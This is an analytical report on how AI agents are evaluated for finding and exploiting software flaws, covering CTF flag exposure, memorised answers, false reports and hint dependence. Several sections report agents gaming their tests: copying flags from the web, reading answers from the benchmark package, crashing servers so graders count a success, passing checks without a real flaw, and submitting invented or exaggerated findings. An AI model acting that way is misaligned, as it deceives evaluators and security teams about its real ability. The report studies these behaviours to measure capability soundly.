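The rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.60. The cuts differ by only about five points between models, and the choice of model explains almost none of the variation between runs, while the choice of suite explains much more. The six models probably changed places because their scores were so close that small differences in the cut could reorder them. That is a good reason to ignore small leads on a CTF leaderboard, but it doesn't show that some models owe their position to shortcuts. The old and new rankings agreed best on Cybench, the suite with the most doubtful flags, where the correlation was 0.88. On Hack The Box it was −0.06.

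#### How far to trust the labels

Models did most of the labelling. Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models being tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run independently, and their results were close. Security researchers then re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases in which the tool had found no exploit.

If those error rates held throughout, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would be misclassified, so the true share of earned flags would be slightly lower than in the table. However, the sample is small. In another check, the reconstructed runs scored 98.3 out of 100 for accuracy, but models also did that check.

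CTF-ABACUS also had no reference solutions to compare the runs with. The intended solution to an easy puzzle may be a single command, so even a human reviewer may not be able to tell an exploit from a shortcut.

There doesn't seem to be a simpler way to get the same information. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags with an attack behind them and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was no use for telling them apart. The same command can occur in either case. Listing the readable text in a program, for example, may be proper analysis or may simply reveal a flag that someone left there.

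### Remembered and copied answers

Only 17 of the 1,056 flags came from memory or an outside source, but other experiments found more contamination. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents running GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five competitions in 2025, while the puzzles were new and had no public solutions. To avoid distorting the contests, the agents shared one team account, which submitted only the first correct flag for each puzzle. The agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3% of the live puzzles.

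Either contamination or harder puzzles could produce that gap, so Lee and colleagues also tested two of the models on the same NYU puzzles with an instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about the task. Successes fell from 49 of 360 runs (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%). If the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, so some of the drop may be unrelated to remembered solutions.

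The evidence on web search is much stronger. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of them to copy a flag and eight to follow a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the answers, and read the flag from it. Across three models and 180 puzzles, the rise comes to 62 extra solves, so copying could account for nearly all of it.

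(He and colleagues, in their survey, report 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop in success after their removal. The 71 were web lookups, and the 29% is the relative drop in the separate experiment with the changed instructions.)

Banning web search altogether may make an agent do worse than it would in a real attack, because it couldn't look up techniques as human players routinely do during a contest.

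Successful copying is rarer in some other tests. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found that cheating produced a correct answer in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. NIST traced three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to OpenAI's o3. Attempts may be far more common than successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs.

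Recall is harder to spot because it leaves no web request in the log. *Reveree* (2026) tested for it by giving models only a puzzle's description, with no files or tools, and asking for the flag. Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the puzzles from picoCTF, the competition that supplied InterCode-CTF's tasks. For another 18.5%, it gave a string that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. No model produced an exact flag from NYU CTF Bench. The percentages fit a set of 27 picoCTF puzzles, so 7.4% is probably two flags, but it is hard to see how a model could produce even one without having seen it before.

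A model can also appear to have solved a challenge when it has only recalled the flag. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes a finding by the developers of EnIGMA, another scaffold. A model sometimes wrote a command, an invented response to it and a remembered flag in a single message, without interacting with the target.

CTF-ABACUS detects recall of this kind because the flag appears only in the model's text. It can't detect when a model remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out, because the trace looks the same as if the model had worked out the method itself. The count of 17 is therefore best read as a minimum.

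### Contamination in tests built on real vulnerabilities

Memorization is at least as much of a problem for suites built on known CVEs, because the flaw's description and fix are usually public, and sometimes an exploit is too. Their graders can also accept false successes. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents sometimes crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of exploiting the assigned flaw, and the grader counted this as a success. NIST reports that this happened in at least 4.8% of logs. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two fixes that close similar shortcuts and lowered agents' success rates.

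The clearest case of suspected memorization is Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which it reached even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites "contamination concerns" as the reason for the newer internal version of the benchmark, which contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The table also includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose results OpenAI published later in September.

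| Model | Public ExploitBench | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% or 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

OpenAI published two figures for Astra. Its launch page gives 39.0%, while the appendix it added to the system card on 22 September gives 31.5% and doesn't explain the difference. The launch page also confirms both scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its table lists 5.5%, which a footnote attributes to the test's limit of 300 turns. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first score and a little over three times the second.

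#### Memory or harder tasks?

OpenAI changed more than the dates, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not by itself prove memorisation. The new version includes attacks on official Chrome releases, while the public one uses only the browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score may be below 100%.

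The scoring changed too, and this could matter more than anything else. Public ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts ends in code execution. The new score is a rate of code execution, and 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws, which isn't a whole number. It must therefore be an average over repeated attempts. Suppose that Astra had the same 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw. The chance of failing five times in a row would be

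0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08,

so under the public rule Astra would score about 92%. At the other extreme, Astra might always succeed on some flaws and always fail on the rest, and its score would stay at 39%. The change in scoring could thus explain most of Astra's fall or none of it. The success rate for each flaw would settle the matter.

There is also evidence that Astra can succeed without remembering the answer. During the new test, it found and used two zero-days, which it can't have remembered because nobody had published them. On SRE-Bench, which uses 19 privately developed programs, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SRE-Bench tests the analysis of compiled programs, so this is only indirect evidence about building exploits, but it does show that Astra can do well on new material.

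Memory probably inflated the public score, since OpenAI found Astra recalling a published flaw in one of the tasks. The published numbers aren't enough to tell by how much. A cleaner experiment would score the 41 old flaws the same way as the 20 new ones, against the same Chrome releases, and compare the two sets.

The weaker models dropped further. By the appendix's figures, GPT-6 Sol's public score was about four fifths of Astra's, but it succeeded about a sixth as often on the new flaws. Partial credit may explain much of that difference, since a model can earn most of the marks for a flaw on public ExploitBench without running its own code. The models for which OpenAI gives both scores ranked in the same order on both tests, apart from the two Sols, which are too close to separate. Someone using the public suite to choose between Astra and GPT-6 Sol would have picked the stronger model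 but badly underestimated its lead.

### Fresh puzzles, trace review and partial credit

New puzzles are the best protection against remembered and copied answers, but they don't stay new. Cybench uses contests from 2022 to 2024 to limit overlap with the training data of the time, and a model trained in 2026 may have seen every write-up. OpenAI's summer flaws will lose their novelty in the same way. New puzzles can also be carelessly designed and expose their flags as easily as old ones. In the CTF-ABACUS audit, the target exposed 151 of the 171 unsupported flags.

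Trace review catches exposed flags, and it can be more reliable when reviewers know the intended solution. NIST describes such a system at CAISI, in which several reviewer models read each Cybench log alongside the official write-up and a reference exploit, then rate their confidence that the agent cheated. Trace review still doesn't show whether the model remembered the method. To detect that, *Reveree* also changes surface features that a model relying on memory would need, while keeping the underlying task the same. Published scores usually come without the traces, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's own review.

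Flag-only scoring also gives zero to a run that gets most of the way to a break-in. Partial credit addresses this weakness. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a set of ten vulnerable virtual machines, each with a list of checkpoints such as recovering a password, getting a first foothold and gaining administrator rights. One model summarises the agent's log and another identifies which checkpoints the agent passed.

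Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested ten models. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest passed 5%. Counting only final flags might have hidden that difference, because in early tests no agent captured the final flag on any of the machines. The results don't describe the best models of 2026, because the researchers set a price ceiling and stopped each run after 60 steps.

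Checkpoints give more detail than a flag, but checking them is less simple and less certain. Human raters agreed well on the checkpoints, with a coefficient of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best pairing of a model that writes summaries with a model that judges them reached 0.72 agreement with the humans on a similar scale. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was below zero whichever model judged them, so a poor summary can ruin the score.

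DeepRed takes its checkpoints from public write-ups, so every one of its machines has a published solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filter known write-ups from the search results but can't rule out that the models saw them in training. Each machine also has a single known route, and an agent that found another might lose credit. The method can't score an attack on software that nobody has yet broken into, because no write-up would exist to provide the checkpoints.

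## What changes when no solution is guaranteed?

A CTF task gives an agent a guaranteed flaw, its rough location, and a signal of success. An agent searching real code may have none of these. Without a guaranteed flaw, it starts to report flaws that aren't there. Without a named target, it uses more resources for each success. Without a success signal, someone has to sort the real findings from the false ones by hand. The success signal usually helps the most of the three, but it is also the easiest to recreate outside a test.

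### Rare flaws and false reports

A capture-the-flag challenge is built to contain a flaw, so the agent only has to work out where it is, and its best guess is often good enough. Most real code is sound, so the agent must also decide whether a flaw exists at all.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a security flaw. A detector catches 80% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It reports 0.8 × 5 = 4 real flaws and 0.05 × 9,995 ≈ 500 false ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are true, is 4/504, or about 0.8%. In general,

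precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of functions that are flawed, r the share of flaws caught and f the share of sound functions wrongly flagged. When flaws are this rare, almost everything depends on f. A detector that caught all five flaws would add one true report and still leave 500 false ones. For half of the reports to be true at the original catch rate, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.04%, or one sound function in 2,500.

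Dolan-Gavitt (2025), who works at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to find flaws in web applications, makes the same argument in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, using the example of a medical test for a rare disease. Dolan-Gavitt reports that simply asking a model whether a vulnerability is real produces very many false positives.

A benchmark can hide the problem if half of its functions are flawed. Given 50 flawed and 50 sound functions, the same detector would make 40 true reports and two or three false ones, a precision of about 94%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on a roughly balanced set of 150 functions, and they wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound ones. The paper promotes its own specialised model, which wrongly flagged only 9.7% and had a precision of 90.4%. The published figures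 imply it caught about 85% of the flaws. At those rates, it would report about 4 real flaws and 970 false ones in the program with 10,000 functions, a precision of 0.4%.

Agents can do better than this. The models in that test judged each function from its text and couldn't run anything. An agent also doesn't have to give a verdict on every function. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then searched the highest-rated files first. If such ratings narrowed the 10,000 functions to 500 that included all five flaws, the detector in the example would still find four of them but raise only about 25 false alarms.

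### Heelan's runs of o3

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), gives an early count of true and false reports on real code. Heelan tested whether OpenAI's model o3 could find a flaw that he had already found by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model received about 3,300 lines of code, with instructions to look for one class of memory error and to prefer no report to a false one. It had no tools, so it couldn't test its findings.

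In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, made 28 false reports and concluded 66 times that there was no bug. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) About 22% of its reports were true, far more than in the base-rate example. But Heelan had chosen code known to contain a flaw, and in code without flaws every report would have been false.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw in only one run of 100. But other reports described a flaw Heelan hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. The fall from eight successes to one may exaggerate the effect of the extra code, since the larger input gave o3 a second real flaw to report instead.

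Running a model many times helps only if someone can check the results cheaply. With an 8% chance per run, 20 independent runs would find the flaw at least once with probability

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

The same 20 runs would also produce five or six false reports, and a person would have to read them all. Heelan told a commenter that with a way to verify solutions, it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output were nonsense.

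### Checks that run the code

Suppose every report in the base-rate example had to include an input that crashed the program. The agent couldn't produce one for a sound function, so the 500 false reports would disappear. If it produced one for three of the four real flaws, three true reports would remain. This check would lose one real flaw but save someone from reading 500 false reports. Even a check that let through one in every 1,000 false reports would leave only half a false report on average.

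Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Anthropic sent the Firefox project 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found this way, and all of them proved real. But a crash doesn't show that a bug matters, so in later searches the team had another copy of the model judge whether each bug was real and interesting.

Many flaws in web applications don't cause a crash. To detect these, testers can hide a canary, a string too random to guess, where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got in. A canary is in effect a CTF flag placed in real software. XBOW hid canaries in applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and ran its agents against each application 100 times for each of several classes of flaw. At the time of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities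 and had about 650 more issues waiting.

XBOW can also check some flaws in systems where it can't hide a canary string. The agent supplies evidence, and an ordinary program replays it and looks for the expected effect. Stricter evidence requirements reject more false reports but also some real flaws. Models also find ways around weak checks. Dolan-Gavitt describes three occasions when a model passed XBOW's check for one kind of web flaw without finding the flaw. Canaries are harder to cheat because the model would have to guess the string.

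#### Flaws that have no such check

Memory errors are easy to check because they make a program do something that no correct program should do. Logic errors are harder to check because the code can run normally. If an online shop accepts the same voucher twice, for example, this is wrong only because the owner didn't want it to happen. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their nearly perfect validation when Mythos Preview reports logic bugs.

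Access control failures are also hard to check automatically. When one customer opens another's invoice, the server sends an ordinary page to a logged-in user, and an automatic check would have to know who is allowed to see what. A person can make some of these flaws checkable by hiding a canary in another user's private profile, and XBOW found a flaw in Redmine, a project management system, with canaries placed by hand. This works when the flaw reveals a secret, but someone would have to write a separate test for the voucher. An agent may also reach a canary by a permitted route, since some home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file.

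When an ordinary program can't check a finding, developers often have another model do it. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a bug-hunting agent with a second bot used only to disprove its findings, which cut false positives from 80% to 60% of findings. If the second bot rejected no real findings, it removed five in eight of the false ones, leaving three false findings for every two real ones. Cloudflare recommends using different models to find flaws and to check them, which should help as long as the two make different mistakes.

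Fixed rules aren't always reliable either. Dahiya and colleagues say the confirmation step in one of their systems cannot produce false positives "by construction", yet they report a false positive rate of under 20% for the whole system.

### False reports in 2026

By 2026, the best systems produced far fewer false reports than o3 had. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares how often reports were correct across published results on real software. These include Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Results look much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, reports that Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities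 and that curl's security team accepted one of them.

| Reports | Who judged them | Share accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on part of the Linux kernel, 2025 (about 36 reports) | Heelan | 22% | Heelan |
| XBOW's agent on the bounty site HackerOne, mid-2025 (886 closed reports) | The programmes that received them | 72% | Lbath and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects, May 2026 (1,752) | Mostly independent security firms | 90.6% | Anthropic |
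| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, 2026 | A security firm | 96% | Lbath and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May 2026 (5) | curl's security team | 20% | Stenberg |
| Another AI-generated batch on curl, 2026 (45) | curl's maintainers | 11% | Stenberg |

Open-weight models can also reach high precision. Lbath and colleagues cite a published scaffold running DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose reports on one production codebase were 94.5% correct in October 2026.

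Part of the spread comes from what the judges counted as a correct report. Of the 45 reports on curl, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no bug in the other four. The batch is 91% correct if any real defect counts, but 11% correct if only vulnerabilities do. A crash detector can't make this distinction, because whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on what an attacker could reach and what the project promises its users.

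People also judge only a selection of the reports. Anthropic's reviewers assessed only findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity, and they confirmed that rating for 62.4% of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the company's claim of about 91% true positives because its public ledger later listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. Those two numbers don't give a false positive rate, because 2,096 other findings were with maintainers and not yet marked as fixed. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

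Lbath and colleagues measured precision because nobody knows which flaws a system has missed in real software. Missed flaws don't lower precision, so a system can score well by reporting only the few flaws it is surest of. Testers need software with known flaws to measure misses, and software with no flaws to measure false alarms properly.

Apart from the handful of AIxCC challenges without a planted flaw, few tests include targets with nothing to find. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) gave an agent old and new versions of compiled programs and asked which vulnerability the update had fixed. Five of the 25 updates contained no known security fix, and the agent did not invent a vulnerability in any of them. But two of those five pairs were identical files, so there were no changes to misinterpret. The other three are too few to establish a low error rate, because an agent that raised a false alarm half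 the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

### Searching without a named target

The value of knowing where to look is easier to measure. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites modelled on real security failures, each with a hidden flag. An experienced human tester had already solved all ten. When told which site to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, at an expected cost of under $10 per success.

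The researchers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tried superficial tests where a human tester would have narrowed the search. The increase in cost understates the drop in performance because it excludes the challenges that the agents no longer solved.

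It probably also understates how hard it is to search a real company's domain, because the test domain was full of sites with flaws and the agents could still use flags to confirm success. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without a clear signal of success, agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings, but the two companies give no counts.

In the researchers' one real case, Wiz's monitoring software had raised an alert about a customer's server, and the investigators wanted to know how the intruder had got in. The agent was given three web directories as a starting point and spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator started again with a much larger list of possible directories and found an exposed management page with a default password in about five minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the three directories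 led the agent in the wrong direction. The investigator trusted the alert as a sign that there was something to find, a guarantee that most searches lack.

Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on the source code of the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Dividing the total by the cost of that run would exaggerate the value of knowing where to look, because the other runs produced several dozen further findings.

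#### Sound machines among the vulnerable ones

In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to what they call the "presumption of guilt" in CTF tasks, where every machine the agent faces has a flaw. Their benchmark has 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine each and seven "blended" tasks with several machines, in which the agent doesn't know how many flaws there are. The machines without flaws run fully updated copies of common applications such as WordPress. Agents had five attempts at each task.

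| Model | Single machine | Blended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the sound machines, but their design can't show this. Only two of the seven blended tasks contain any sound machines. The other five each contain only three vulnerable machines, and one of these five is the paper's own example of the harm done by sound machines. The blended scores are consistent with a total of 19 vulnerable machines, only four of which shared a task with sound ones. An agent also had 80 steps for a single machine but 150 for a whole blended task, or about 50 per machine when there were three to attack. The lower scores may mostly reflect the difficulty of handling several targets with fewer steps for each.

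A better test would present the same vulnerable machine first alone and then among secure ones, with enough extra steps to examine them all. It would also count false claims, which PACEbench's flag check automatically rejects, although Liu and colleagues note that many models submitted invented flags. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

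### FrontierCyber's open path

FrontierCyber sets outcomes that can be checked but does not prescribe how the agent should reach them. Irregular defines each challenge by its environment, objective and configuration. The environment is the real system, such as a phone or a database, with its settings and defences. The objective is what the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a restart. The configuration fixes the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent starts as a phone app with no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the Downloads folder.

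A hidden canary proves that the agent reached the objective, and other markers show partial progress. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model probably got information from outside the browser, even if it never reaches the objective.

Irregular estimates a challenge's difficulty in advance by considering the programming language, how closely people have already examined the code, how many flaws it has had, how strong the mitigations are and how many steps are likely to be needed. For phones, it starts with the score for the most similar piece of software and multiplies it by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. After the runs, experts compare the predictions with the routes that models found.

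Real systems also change while the benchmark is in use. An update may close an attack route, or someone may publish a previously unknown flaw. Irregular therefore records dated snapshots, which fix the versions, objectives, configurations and scoring. It considers two models comparable only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time. Even on identical software, a model tested in September may have an advantage over one tested in June if a flaw became public in between. Some challenges deliberately use an old version with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately because they measure exploitation rather than discovery.

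FrontierCyber removes the guarantee that a flaw exists and the directions to it, but keeps a fixed goal and an unmistakable success signal. This setup is realistic for many attacks, because an intruder who gains control of a machine can usually tell, and anyone can run a copy of an open-source program and watch for crashes. It is less realistic for logic errors, which may produce no signal at all.

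### Reading a failure when no solution is known

When an agent fails a task with a known solution, the failure shows that it couldn't find a solution under the test conditions, but a task without a known solution may have been impossible. Astra reached 38% of FrontierCyber's objectives. Those may have been the only achievable ones, or every objective may have been achievable and Astra missed 62% of them.

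Repeated failures make it less likely that a route exists, but how much less depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the chance that a usable flaw exists is initially 50%, and that the agent would find it in 8% of runs, as o3 did with Heelan's shorter input. If ten independent runs all fail, the chance that the flaw exists is still

0.5 × 0.92¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.92¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.30.

With a 30% success rate per run, the same ten failures would bring it down to about 3%. On a new target nobody knows the success rate, and runs of the same model are rarely independent, because they tend to overlook the same things. In Wiz Research and Irregular's test, no run solved the challenge that required searching public code repositories for leaked passwords. If the human tester hadn't solved it beforehand, those failures would have looked like evidence that the site was secure.

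Once any model or person reaches a FrontierCyber objective, we know that every other model that failed on the same snapshot missed a route that existed. Failures on the objectives that Astra reached are therefore informative about weaker models. This reasoning doesn't help interpret failures on the seven Elite challenges, which no model has solved.

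## How much do models depend on being told about the vulnerability?

An agent that fails to break an unfamiliar program may lack the skill or may have looked in the wrong place. Testers can separate these explanations by varying how much they tell the agent about the same flaw. Models from 2024 and early 2025 usually failed without a description of the flaw. The best models of 2026 find some flaw in most of the projects they search, but often not the one the testers had chosen.

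### The 87% result

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications. ("One-day" is another name for N-day.) GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it.

Because the sample has only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 62% to 96% with the description and 1% to 30% without it. The description clearly helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Both success rates also count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. With the description, 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Without it, only one flaw was exploited, so between one and five of the 75 attempts succeeded, or 1% to 7%.

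Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description helped only with finding the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of them. The description probably also helped with the attack, for instance by naming the vulnerable page. The agent could also search the web, where the details of a CVE might lead it to further write-ups.

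GPT-4 had more to search without the vulnerability description, but it took fewer actions on average, about 21 compared with 24 when it had the description. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-4 could hold only a limited amount of text at once.

The 87% figure probably spread because the rest of the paper made it so striking. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two vulnerability scanners all scored zero, although the scanners couldn't be run on several of the flaws. The agent was 91 lines of code, and Fang and colleagues estimated that an exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert. But later surveys don't always report the conditions behind the figure. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) repeats the 87% and mentions that GPT-4 had the descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports the experiment without mentioning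 the descriptions, the 7% or the sample size. It also calls the scanners commercial, although both were open-source.

### Hints about web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on 40 critical CVEs in web applications. The researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, with five attempts per flaw. In one condition, the agent got the application's address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. In the other, it also got the public summary of the flaw.

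The summary helped much less than in the GPT-4 experiment, but published figures differ on how much. According to the results section of the CVE-Bench paper, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the summary and 25% with it. The introduction gives 13% as the best score with the summary. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published CVE-Bench results, lists 10% without and 12.5% with. The difference is therefore either five of the 40 flaws or one.

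The difference is small partly because CVE-Bench accepts any attack that achieves one of the eight outcomes. AutoGPT, one of the three scaffolds, did better over five attempts without the summary because it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the described ones. In a payroll system, for example, the login form was easier to break than the page named in the CVE.

GPT-4o's scores don't show how current models perform. *CyberEvolver* also lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was given neither the summary nor the source code. That score covers 34 of the 40 tasks and comes from the original version of the benchmark, whose graders accepted some failed attacks. The flaws had also been public since 2024, so the model may have remembered some of them. Two research agents from early 2026 reached only 30%, even with five attempts per flaw, so the 90% needs to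 be confirmed on the repaired version.

#### Partial hints in BountyBench

CVE-Bench either gives the description or withholds it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, added steps in between. Their benchmark has 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete a project belonging to another organisation. Zhang and colleagues used four hint conditions, which for this flaw were:

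- the code and the running system, with no hint;
- the weakness class from a standard catalogue, here an authorisation bypass;
- the class and the title of the bounty report, which says that the bug allows the deletion of any organisation's project;
- the full report.

The first three conditions use the Detect task, in which the agent may exploit any of the system's recorded flaws. The full-report condition uses the Exploit task, in which the agent must exploit the flaw described in the report. There the agent also gets a program that checks for the required attack, so it has a better way to test for success as well as a better hint.

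Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's o3, running in the company's coding tool Codex CLI, had the best Detect score without a hint, at 12.5%, and scored 47.5% with the full report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a custom scaffold had the best Exploit score, at 67.5%, but scored only 5% without a hint. GPT-4.1 went from 0% without a hint to 55% with the full report. The agents that were best at exploiting documented flaws were therefore not the best at finding flaws.

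Zhang and colleagues also converted the Detect results into bounty money. Knowing the weakness class raised the eight agents' combined earnings from $9,700 to $18,705. Part of this increase came from several agents finding the same flaws. With each bounty counted once, the total rose from $5,825 to $8,830. Two of the eight agents earned less with the hint, perhaps by chance, since a single large bounty can shift an agent's total.

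An attacker who knows nothing about a flaw can still give the agent a class hint, by telling it to look for one weakness class after another. BountyBench's flaws fall into 27 classes. With the class hint, o3 in Codex CLI cost about $2.40 per flaw, so trying all 27 classes on one system would cost about $66. But in most of those runs, the agent would be looking for a kind of flaw that isn't there and would tend to produce false reports.

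These agents all date from 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page shows average scores of 91% to 100% for ten agents, but those agents also run on 2025-era models. Only 28% of the agent-task combinations have a result, so the averages aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

### Hints about large C and C++ projects

CyberGym tests models at four levels of information, from the code alone to the code with a description of the flaw, a crash trace and the patch. Given only the code, GPT-4.1 in the open-source scaffold OpenHands reproduced 3.5% of the target flaws, far fewer than with the description. This score excludes any other flaws it found. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that, without a description, the model triggered slightly more crashes in the repaired versions of the programs than it did with one. Those crashes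 must come from other flaws, because the repaired versions no longer contain the target flaw.

A CyberGym description gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, but the agent still has to build an input that reaches it. GPT-4.1 often could not, succeeding in fewer than 8% of the tasks whose reference input was longer than 100 bytes. These tasks make up about two thirds of the suite.

Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty. In the original evaluation, the best score with the description was 22.0%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.5-Cyber has since reached 85.6%. These scores measure how well a model can use a description, so they don't show whether it could have found the flaw without one.

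A successful CyberGym result doesn't prove that the model triggered the described flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can pass by triggering a different flaw that crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one.

#### Starting from discovery

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a successor benchmark in which the agent starts without any description of the flaw. It contains 920 known flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, and has to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests. In the patch-only setting, it gets a crashing input and the crash log, and only has to write the patch.

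In the end-to-end setting, any flaw counts. A further check tests whether the patch also stops the crash recorded for the original flaw, which indicates how often the agent addressed the flaw the testers intended. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row, which has no spending limit.

| Model | Patch only | End-to-end, any flaw | End-to-end, original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
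| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The first two models ran on an earlier set of 615 flaws, so part of the improvement could come from the change of tasks. Still, GPT-5.4's 65.9% is more than three times GPT-5.2-Codex's 20.7%. The patch-only scores barely changed between Opus 4.5 and the newer models, so most of the progress was in finding and triggering flaws.

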